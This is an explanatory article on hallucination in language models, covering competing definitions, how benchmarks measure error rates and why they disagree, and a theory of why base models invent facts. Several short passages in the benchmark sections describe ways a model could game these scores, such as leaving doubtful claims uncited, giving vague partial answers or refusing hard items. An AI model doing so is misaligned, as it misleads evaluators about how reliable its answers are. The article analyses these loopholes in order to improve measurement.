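# Hallucinated claims and wrong numbers in language model answers: the types of error and what retrieval, structured output and tools do to them

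## What counts as an error in a model's answer

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. Its answers are fluent and often right, but some contain unsupported statements, figures that do not match the source document, or citations to works that do not exist or are irrelevant. Researchers and journalists call most of these errors "hallucination", but the word has no settled meaning, as Brunello (2026) shows in a survey chapter. The same answer can count as a hallucination under one published definition and not under another, so a model's reported hallucination rate depends on the definition used.

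### From tokens to claims

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Raising a setting called temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens come up more often (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*). The loop has no built-in step that looks up a fact or checks a sum. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) think this word-by-word procedure matters little as a cause of errors. They trace guessing to the statistics of training and to tests that reward a guess over "I don't know". Their argument applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language,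 and they point out that people also produce one word at a time.

The information in an answer can come from two places. *Parametric memory* is what the model can state from training alone. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so the memory becomes out of date. The *context* is the text the model is given when it answers. It consists of the question, the conversation so far, any supplied documents and any results from other programs.

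A *claim* is one statement in an answer that a reader can check by itself. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test built on long conversations, describes splitting an answer into claims and verifying each one as the standard method for open-ended text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) says the split should preserve hedges, since "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and nobody can falsify "likely" unless the model attaches a number to it.

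Take an invented company whose annual report gives revenue, in thousands of dollars, of 42,300 for 2024 and 48,210 for 2025. Someone supplies the report to a model and asks how revenue developed. The model answers:

> Revenue grew 12.3% in 2025 after a new plant opened (annual report, p. 14).

The increase is 5,910, which is 14.0% of 42,300. The report doesn't mention a plant, and page 14 is about pensions. One sentence therefore contains a wrong figure, an unsupported statement and a bad citation, though it is correct that revenue grew in 2025.

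### The published definitions

The oldest distinction still in use, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, comes from work on summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, gave trained annotators 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries of each, four written by neural networks that are now obsolete and one by a journalist. They counted a summary as hallucinated if the article did not support every part of it. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the article; an *extrinsic* one adds material that the article does not contain. More than 70% of the summaries had at least one hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false.

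Two years later, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the field its standard wording. It defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". A hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Maynez and colleagues had sorted errors by where the material came from rather than by its logical relation to the source, so the two papers classify some errors differently. One of the 2020 summaries described the politician Zac Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate" when his party had just picked him to run for mayor of London. Maynez and colleagues counted the error as intrinsic because the words come from the article. But they note that the article does not confirm whether he had been a candidate before,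 which makes the error extrinsic under the 2022 wording. In the revenue answer, 12.3% is intrinsic and the new plant is extrinsic under both definitions.

Both definitions require a source text, but a chatbot often has only a question. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed two different categories, *factuality* and *faithfulness*. A factuality hallucination either contradicts verifiable facts about the world (Edison invented the telephone) or fabricates something that nobody can verify (building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger"). A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input or from the rest of the answer. The model may answer a question that the user wanted translated, contradict a supplied document, or contradict its own reasoning. Under this scheme, 12.3% is a faithfulness error because it conflicts with the report, and it is also a factuality error if the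 report is accurate.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, objected that this conflates factuality with hallucination. Factuality is whether a statement is true, and judging it requires an outside authority. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model had access to. It is extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and the context can neither support nor refute it, and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the context. In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 states that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By the end of 2024 that is false, but it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. In another, a model has a document in its context that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and a user asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers Paris, which is where the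 Games were actually held, but the answer is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

This definition is hard to apply because hardly anyone outside the developer can inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues draw their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most leading models trained on it. Fan and colleagues otherwise share the definition, but argue that a model may have learned a fact elsewhere, so disagreement with a Wikipedia article does not prove disagreement with the training data. They instead have the model cite its sources, which they then read. The definition's categories also overlap. Bang and colleagues extend "intrinsic" to content that the input merely fails to support, so the new plant example could fall under both headings.

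Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort errors by whether the model could have answered correctly. When a model gets a question wrong, they ask it again many times with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If the model ever answers correctly, they call the error a *semantic illusion*. If it never answers correctly and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a *confabulation*. If it never answers correctly but sometimes expresses uncertainty, they don't count the error as a hallucination. The field uses the term much more loosely. In their audit of papers from five large conferences with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinct from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported separating the two in their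 own work.

Some writers would drop the word "hallucination" altogether. In psychology it means a perception without a stimulus, and a text model perceives nothing. The word entered computing through computer vision, where Ji and colleagues find it used in a positive sense, for sharpening images and filling in their missing parts. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that fill a gap in memory without intent to deceive. In a study of researchers' views cited by Kim and colleagues, 40.46% preferred "fabrication". *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues for "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, because the program produces text designed to look true and cannot care whether it is. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, in Times Higher Education, replies that Frankfurt's project was a moral one and that the label misreads both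 the philosophy and the technology. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) rejects hallucination, confabulation and bullshitting as metaphors because none of them improves anyone's understanding of factual errors. Liu and colleagues consider "hallucination" too entrenched to ban, which is probably right. A new word would not remove much ambiguity anyway, since "confabulation" already has both a broad clinical sense and the narrow one used by Kim and colleagues.

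A good deal of the disagreement is only about names. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, built a scheme of 11 categories on top of the factuality and faithfulness pair and matched each category to terms from earlier work. Seven of the 11 bear on false or unsupported content:

| What goes wrong | Category in Xu and colleagues | Names for it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contradicts the supplied text | Contradiction with input content | Context inconsistency; input-conflicting hallucination |
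| The answer adds something the supplied text does not support | Baseless information | Evident or subtle introduction of baseless information; detached hallucination |
| The answer contradicts itself | Contradiction within output content | Logical inconsistency; context-conflicting hallucination |
| The model gets a single fact wrong | Factual recall error | Failure on knowledge memorization |
| The model mixes up or misreads several facts | Factual inference error | Failure on knowledge applying; time wrap |
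| The answer introduces a thing that does not exist | Fabricated entity | Generated golem; invented information |
| The answer makes up something about a real thing | Fictional attribution | Virtual voice |

The table's terms "context inconsistency" and "context-conflicting" look like synonyms but name different errors. Huang and colleagues use the first for a conflict with the document the user supplied, while the 2023 survey that coined "context-conflicting" uses it for a conflict with what the model itself has already written. Figures and citations have no category of their own. The 12.3% counts as a contradiction with input content only because the input included a table, and the same wrong figure given from memory would be a factual recall error. The citation to page 14 doesn't fit any category well.

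### What the checker compares, and what is wrong

Sorting errors only by which item is wrong does not work either. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), van Deemter gives the example of a weather system whose input is that the temperature is above 22 degrees Celsius. The output "above 21" is true but weaker than the input, "above 23" may or may not be true, and "below 22" contradicts the input. A scheme by Thomson and Reiter, which sorts errors into categories such as wrong numbers, wrong names and wrong words, puts all three under "incorrect number". Van Deemter proposes asking instead whether the output follows logically from the input, and the input from the output. This test is exact when the task is to express everything in the input. Van Deemter concedes that it fails on open questions, because there it is hard to say what input the answer is expressing.

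Liu and colleagues fill that gap by making the standard of comparison explicit. Every definition of hallucination, they argue, assumes a reference world that fixes what is true, a view (the part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy, which settles which source wins when sources disagree. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the answer, $C(y)$ for the claims in it, and $T_{W,P}$ for a function that labels a claim true, false or unknown, given the reference world $W$ and the policy $P$. The answer hallucinates if and only if

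$$\exists\, c \in C(y):\; T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

Their opening example is a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone grading summaries would mark that as a contradiction of the source, but someone grading general knowledge would mark it correct. If the formula is applied to the revenue answer with the annual report as the reference world, the claim about the new plant is "unknown", so it counts as a hallucination only if the evaluator adds a rule that the report is complete. Maynez and colleagues would have counted it as a hallucination.

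We can sort the errors in that answer without defining hallucination. We only need to know what the checker compares the answer with (the world, the supplied text, or the source the answer cites) and what is wrong (a claim, a figure, or a citation).

An *invented claim* is a statement that the model presents as fact without any evidence for it in its context or its training. A *wrong-number error* is a figure that is false or does not match its source, whatever the cause. Fan and colleagues check separately for two kinds of citation error. A *reference failure* is a citation to a work that does not exist or that the answer identifies wrongly. A *content failure* is a citation to a real work that does not support the claim.

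| Part of the answer | Against the world | Against the supplied report | Against page 14 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "grew 12.3%" | False, if the accounts are right | Contradicts the revenue figures | No support | Wrong-number error |
| "after a new plant opened" | Unknown | Absent | No support | Invented claim |
| "annual report, p. 14" | Report and page exist | Revenue figures are on another page | Page is about pensions | Content failure |

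A citation to page 214 of a 90-page report would be a reference failure instead. The errors are also independent, so correcting either the growth rate or the citation to page 14 would leave the other wrong.

This scheme covers only what an answer states. Xu and colleagues also count omissions and off-task replies as hallucinations. An omission can mislead, as in van Deemter's example of a weather forecast that leaves out a hurricane, but it contains no claim, figure or citation to check. *Abstention*, where the model declines to answer or says it does not know, is not an error under this scheme either, though Kalai and colleagues note that most tests score it no higher than a wrong answer.

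### Lucky guesses, copied falsehoods and bad sums

If the company did open a plant in 2025 but the model had no way of knowing, the claim is true but still invented, because the definition depends on the model's evidence for the claim, not on its truth. Maynez and colleagues call true additions "factual hallucinations" and were willing to accept them in a summary. In their example, a summary correctly dated the London election to 2016, although the article gives no year. The model probably didn't guess the year, since the paper attributes it to background knowledge from pretraining. A fact recalled from parametric memory is not an invented claim, but it is still missing from the supplied text, so a citation to that text would not support it.

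It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it recalled a fact or guessed correctly. The rephrasing test of Kim and colleagues counts one correct reply under any wording as proof that the knowledge is accessible. This does not rule out luck, since a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will eventually get one right. In their data, for the median question that passed, one model answered only 17% of the rephrasings correctly and another only 13%.

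Now suppose that the model divides correctly but the report misprints 2025 revenue, and the true figure is 47,210. The model answers 14.0%, exactly as the table implies, while actual growth was 11.6%. For Ji and colleagues and Bang and colleagues there is no hallucination here. Huang and colleagues would have a factuality error. Some tests even reward this behaviour: *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) includes passages that contradict real-world knowledge, and a model passes by following the passage. On the two questions above, 14.0% is a wrong-number error against the world and correct against the supplied text, and it is the document that needs repair. (If the model also remembers the true figure, it faces a *knowledge conflict*, a disagreement between context and parametric memory.)

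Falsehoods in the training data raise the same problem. Huang and colleagues include "imitative falsehoods", errors that a model repeats from its training text, while Fan and colleagues treat stale or skewed training data as a different kind of failure. Real training text contains errors, but Kalai and colleagues assume in their proofs that it doesn't. Under that assumption, no false statement can have support in the training data, so they can ignore the difference.

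Researchers disagree most about the bad sum. The figure of 12.3% is the increase of 5,910 divided by 48,210, the later year's revenue instead of the earlier one's, so the model may well have read the table correctly and then divided by the wrong number. Fan and colleagues don't call that hallucination, because they define the term purely by groundedness, meaning support from the context or from parametric memory. They treat "1+1=3" as a failure of reasoning, a different capability that deserves its own test. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar distinction in programming, classing `pritn` typed for `print` as a mistake and a call to a function that the library does not contain as a hallucination.

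By contrast, Huang and colleagues class a wrong solution of 2x + 3 = 11 as a "logical inconsistency", which is a type of faithfulness hallucination in their scheme. (The model's answer is x = 3 in their table, but their text misprints it as x = 4, the correct solution.) Kalai and colleagues give miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as an example of an intrinsic hallucination. There is one D, and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Bang and colleagues' definition also seems to cover the miscalculated 12.3%, since that figure is inconsistent with the context. Fan and colleagues say their own definition aligns with that one.

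Fan and colleagues have a good reason to exclude calculation errors, since more documents won't fix a wrong division and a calculator won't stop a model from inventing a plant. But the answer alone seldom reveals the cause. A model could have reached 12.3% by dividing by the wrong year's figure, or by writing down a plausible growth rate without calculating anything, and the reader would see the same sentence. Fan and colleagues' own automatic judge would probably not apply the exclusion either, because it checks whether the cited source supports the claim, and a miscalculated growth rate fails that check like any other unsupported figure. Such errors may seldom arise in their questions, which come from law, medicine, research and programming, but they arise constantly with company accounts, so a wrong-number error has to include miscalculated figures as well as misread and invented ones.

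## How error rates are measured and why they disagree

Two tests can use the same definition of hallucination and still report very different rates for the same model. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. Fan and colleagues report 65%. Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval and for detecting hallucinations, reports a rate above 10%. OpenAI's own chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows 4.5%. Some of the gap arises because some tests ask harder questions and because only OpenAI's figure was measured with web search. The four rates also have different denominators.

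| Source | What counts as an error | Share of what | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | A wrong answer to a short question | Questions the model did not get right | 81% |
| Fan and colleagues | A claim that fails a check of its citation (for code, a response with any invented package or function) | Cited claims checked (for code, all responses) | 65% |
| Vectara | A summary that Vectara's detector flags | Summaries the model wrote | Over 10% |
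| OpenAI | An incorrect claim | All claims in answers to ordinary ChatGPT prompts | 4.5% |

### Short questions with one right answer

AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, consists of 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics, each with a short answer such as a name, a date or a number. The model gets no documents or tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model compares each reply with a reference answer and puts it in one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the reply counts as not attempted.

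Write $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the number of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted replies. Jackson and colleagues define

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}\qquad\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Correct answers appear nowhere in the formula for the rate. It gives the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right, which is very different from the share of its answers that are wrong. Take two invented models and 100 questions:

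| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12% | 13% | 60% | 68 |
| Model B | 48 | 2 | 50 | 2% | 4% | 3.8% | 46 |

Model A gives 92 answers and 80 of them are right, but someone who reads that it "hallucinates 60% of the time" will think that most are false. The rate can also rise as a model improves. If A learns to correctly answer the 8 questions it used to decline, it has 88 right answers and the same 12 wrong ones. Every question it fails to answer correctly now gets a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate is 12/12, or 100%.

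The net score avoids this, but it always subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If the penalty were $\lambda$ times as large, A would score $80-12\lambda$ and B would score $48-2\lambda$, so B would score higher once $\lambda$ exceeded 3.2. A penalty of 3.2 seems low for a wrong drug dose. A model that declines every question scores 0, which would have placed it fourth among 36 models when the test came out in November 2025. The best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

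Scores are now far higher. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference implies that the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly and declined or got partly right about 9%. Its hallucination rate must therefore be about 57%, so the real leader closely resembles model A. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, both from Google, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each.

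LFM3-1.7B came third with a rate of 8%, though it has only 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). Models that small store few facts, so it almost certainly achieved that rate by declining most of the questions. A model that got 5 answers right and 8 wrong and declined 87 questions would also have a rate of 8%, with a net score of −3.

These figures can't be compared with those from 2025, because version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. Artificial Analysis also compared 86 models' scores on the published and secret questions. The scores differed by 0.2 points on average, so developers do not seem to have gained anything by training on the published questions.

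The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes the rate as how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge. This is slightly too narrow, because the grader checks replies against the facts without seeing what the model learned in training, so a falsehood learned there counts the same as an invented claim. A model could lower its rate by giving partial answers, such as "about 25" wherever it was unsure of the decimal, because these enlarge the denominator without adding to the errors.

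### Claims and whole answers

A long answer can be partly right, so testers report either the share of claims that are wrong or the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. If every claim has the same chance $e$ of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with $n$ claims contains an error with probability

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

With $e=5\%$ and ten claims, the formula predicts that 40% of answers contain at least one error. Real errors are not independent. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a conversation's first answer, depending on the model, reappeared in later answers. When errors cluster like this, fewer answers contain an error than the formula predicts.

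The choice between the two rates changes how large an improvement looks. In OpenAI's chart, the older model o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong and GPT-5 with reasoning got 4.5% wrong, a fall of 65%. The share of responses with a major error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%, a fall of 78%. The exclusion of smaller errors is probably the main reason GPT-5's response-level rate is hardly higher than its claim-level rate. At about seven and a half claims per response, the formula above would give 29% for errors of any size.

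A later model shows the opposite pattern. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, its individual claims are 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contain an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. The arithmetic works. If the old model made ten claims per answer and got 10% of them wrong, and the new one gets 7.7% wrong, the new one needs only two or three extra claims per answer to use up nearly all of the gain. (The 23% is itself ambiguous. Taken literally, it requires that no more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims on these prompts were correct. OpenAI may have meant that errors fell by 23%.)

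The rate per claim is more useful to someone who copies single facts out of an answer, while the rate per response is more useful to someone who forwards whole answers to a client.

### Checking a long answer

To measure an error rate per claim, a person or program must divide the answer into claims and check each one. Fan and colleagues trace this method to two earlier systems. FActScore, from 2023, measured the factual precision of long texts by breaking them into "atomic" facts. SAFE, from 2024, added a search engine. In SAFE, a language model extracts the claims and writes Google queries to check each one, taking earlier results into account. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

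SAFE checks claims against the snippets on the search results page, not the full pages. One response cited a physics review for a statement about how hypothetical particles called leptoquarks affect a rare decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described the review only in general terms. A judge that could open the full text found that the review does discuss the effect.

That judge is the one Fan and colleagues built for HALLUHARD, their test on long conversations. It works in four steps:

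1. A language model extracts each claim together with the source cited for it.
2. A planner searches the web, gets five candidate sources per search, and decides whether it has enough evidence or should refine the query. It may search up to five times. In each round it normally picks at most two web pages and one PDF to read in full.
3. The program cuts these texts into blocks and keeps the blocks most relevant to the claim, up to roughly 1,500 words.
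4. A judging model looks for a reference failure or a content failure, and either one makes the claim count as hallucinated. If the judge cannot decide, it passes the case to a model that can search the web freely.

Each step affects the rate. Take the faulty answer about the invented company, "Revenue grew 12.3% in 2025 after a new plant opened (annual report, p. 14)". An extractor might find two claims, that revenue grew 12.3% in 2025 and that a new plant opened. The annual report supports neither, so the error rate is 100%. If the extractor also lists "revenue grew in 2025" as a separate claim, which the report does support, the rate is 67%. If the judge then reads only page 14, which is about pensions, all three claims fail and the rate is 100% again.

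HALLUHARD's extractor skips claims without a citation. If the model had left out "(annual report, p. 14)", the sentence would not have counted toward the errors or the total. The test instructs models to cite a source for every factual claim, but a model that left its doubtful claims uncited would get a better score than it deserved. Fan and colleagues also check at most five randomly chosen claims per response, so that long answers do not count for more than short ones. They argue that this limits the advantage of saying little. This seems to me only a partial remedy, because the claims sampled from a vague answer would still be vague.

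For code, the test uses a rate per response because a function that looks invented in isolation may be defined elsewhere in the answer. The overall averages, such as the 30% for the best model with web search, therefore combine three rates per claim with one rate per response.

### How reliable the judges are

To test their judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and check the claims in ten responses to research questions. This took the students about ten hours. The judge found every claim that the students found, and seven valid ones that at least one of them had missed. The table shows how often the verdicts on the claims agreed:

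| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| First student and second student | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HALLUHARD judge and the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The ten responses yielded only about 120 claims, so the HALLUHARD judge's lead over the OpenAI model on content amounts to three or four claims. Even if the claims were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 87.9% would run from roughly 82% to 94%, which includes the figure for the two students. This sample is too small to establish the ranking, though the new judge may well be the best of the three and costs about a third as much as the OpenAI one.

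In a second check, one person reviewed the judge's verdicts on 100 claims from the legal questions and agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content. Seeing the verdicts first may have made the reviewer more likely to agree.

Most of the disputes over content are about how strict to be, which is also why the two students disagreed with each other. One answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice to help struggling pupils with guiding questions. The judge rejected the claim because the book does not contain the sample questions that the answer listed, but the OpenAI model and the students accepted it as a fair paraphrase with added examples. In a trademark case, the judge was too lenient and accepted a general rule about puns that the court had never stated. It can also be pedantic about references, and failed one for giving the article's last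 page as 644 instead of 645.

If a judge gets one verdict in eight wrong and all its mistakes go the same way, a measured rate of 30% could mean a true rate of 18% or 42%. The mistakes in the examples above go both ways, so some should cancel out, and a comparison between two models is safer than either figure alone. Judge mistakes distort low rates more. If 2% of a model's claims are false, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 5% of the sound ones, the measured rate is about 7%, and most of that is judge error.

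### Summaries of a supplied text

Vectara's leaderboard uses a task that is easier to check, in which the model must summarise an article using only the information in it. Vectara's own detector, a model called HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The current set has over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sport to medicine.

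This measures faithfulness to the supplied text, not knowledge or truth, so the ranking is very different from a ranking by knowledge. In the launch results, from late 2025, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest error rate, 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time, had 13.6%.

AA-Omniscience and Vectara also treat refusals differently. On AA-Omniscience, declining a question lowers the hallucination rate because it enlarges the denominator. Vectara excludes refusals from the calculation. A model could still improve its rate by refusing to summarise the hardest articles, so Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its launch ranking included only models that summarised at least 95%.

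Rates were higher for longer articles. Vectara expected this, but the cause isn't clear. Summaries can be up to a fifth of the article's length, so a longer article allows a longer summary with more claims, any of which could fail the check. The launch post also doesn't report how often HHEM agrees with human readers, which matters because every result depends on HHEM and Vectara sells it.

### Reductions without a base rate

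Developers often announce how much a model's error rate has fallen without giving the rate itself. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), for example, introduced a new default model for ChatGPT in May. It reports that the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It does not state either model's error rate. A cut of 52.5% could take the rate from 40% to 19%, or from 2% to just under 1%. At 19%, nearly one claim in five would still be false, and the answers would be too unreliable to use without checking.

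"Fewer hallucinated claims" could also mean a smaller number of false claims rather than a smaller share of claims that are false. The same announcement describes the new model's answers as tighter, and an answer with half as many claims will contain about half as many false ones even if the model is no more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published the same day, suggests that the figures are shares, because it reports the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one. The grader is a language model with web access, and its description doesn't include how often it agrees with human checkers.

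The system card shows absolute rates only in a chart, and OpenAI warns that they do not reflect how often errors occur in everyday use. OpenAI picked these prompts because models tend to fail on them. That choice makes sense, since a test on which every model makes few errors can't detect progress, but it means the reduction may not carry over to everyday use either.

Another problem is that the flagged conversations come from users of OpenAI's earlier models, so they are cases in which those models are known to have gone wrong. A new model with just as many blind spots, but different ones, would do better on this set without being more accurate overall. Testing on more representative prompts would settle whether a new model is more accurate. On such prompts, OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.5 (the larger model, released in April) fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that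 the increase is at least partly an artefact of the way it removes personal details from conversations, and says it will investigate.

Later announcements follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cuts factual error rates by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on all three of its prompt sets. If the high-stakes prompts and the grader stayed the same, the two reductions compound, and Sol makes about 19% as many errors on those prompts as GPT-5.3 Instant did. That is a large improvement, but neither announcement's text gives the GPT-5.3 Instant error rate needed to calculate Sol's.

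In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) replaced the error rate per claim with two measures per response: whether the answer contains any error, and whether it repeats an error that a user had flagged. The second is weaker evidence of accuracy, since a model can avoid the flagged error and make a new one. In the card's text, OpenAI states only that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

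## Invented claims

An invented claim can look like a popular falsehood or an outdated fact, but nothing in the model's training text or prompt supports it. Suppose someone asks a model where the invented company makes its products, without supplying the annual report, and the model names a plant that doesn't exist. If dozens of websites copied a mistaken news story about such a plant, the model has repeated a popular falsehood. If the company demolished the plant after the model's training ended, the answer is out of date. The model has invented the plant only if no training text connects it with the company. Cleaner training text would fix a copied falsehood, and newer text would fix an outdated fact. Neither helps when no text states where the plants are, and the model then has to answer that it doesn't have the information.

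Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) make the same distinction in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. They count a made-up birth date for Barack Obama as a hallucination, but not "The Earth is flat" if the model copied it from its training data.

Repeating a question is a rough test of whether the answer is invented. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such variation as typical of answers given without knowledge. A falsehood repeated in many training documents should produce the same answer each time. However, a consistent answer proves little, because a model can also repeat the same invention.

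### Why true training text still leads to false answers

Kalai and colleagues have the most developed theory of why models invent things. They published it as a preprint in 2025 and revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The first half concerns the *base model*, which is the model after pretraining on a large body of text but before *post-training*, when the developer teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. The argument has four premises:

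1. The training text contains no errors. Errors would only make the result worse.
2. A model that can generate text can also judge it. It gives every text a probability, so anyone can turn it into a classifier that accepts a text as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold.
3. Pretraining makes the model *calibrated*. Here this means that the accepted texts, taken as a group, get about the same total probability from the model as they have in the training distribution.
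4. For some facts, no classifier can tell valid from invalid text, because nothing in the training data bears on them.

It follows that the model generates false text at a rate tied to the classifier's mistakes. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible but false ones. Write $p$ for the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ for the model's distribution. The error rate $\text{err}$ is the total probability that $\hat p$ gives to $\mathcal E$. To test the classifier, show it a text drawn from $p$ half of the time and a random member of $\mathcal E$ the other half. It accepts a text $x$ if $\hat p(x)>1/|\mathcal E|$, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of texts it gets wrong. Then

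$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

The fraction is small when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is about 0.5%. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the probabilities that $\hat p$ and $p$ give to the accepted texts.

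The factor of 2 holds for both kinds of mistake the classifier can make. If it accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, but the text comes up in the test with a probability of only $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Now suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model must then put about 30% of its own probability below the threshold too. Each text there has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the valid ones account for at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ in total, and nearly all of the 30% goes to false texts.

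Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. If the model gave the accepted texts too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the training loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss has no such gap.

### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are the standard case of a fact without a pattern, since no rule connects a name to a date. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the *singleton rate*, $\text{sr}$. This is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

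$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-s_N$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and $s_N$, which equals $(6\ln N+35)/\sqrt N$, shrinks as the training data grow. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new by the share of past observations that occurred only once. If one statement in five is about a person whom the data mention nowhere else, then about one further statement in five will be about somebody who isn't in the data at all. A calibrated model answers questions about such people as often as the training text would, and a date picked from 365 is nearly always wrong.

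Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as follows: if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is approximate, because correction terms lower the bound by about 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples and by more than 12 with one million, to below 8%. The singleton rate is a share of statements rather than of people. If 80 statements give Einstein's birthday and 20 give the birthdays of 20 other people, the rate is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people appear once. The error rate is the share of all responses, including abstentions, that are wrong when questions come up as often as they do in training, so someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

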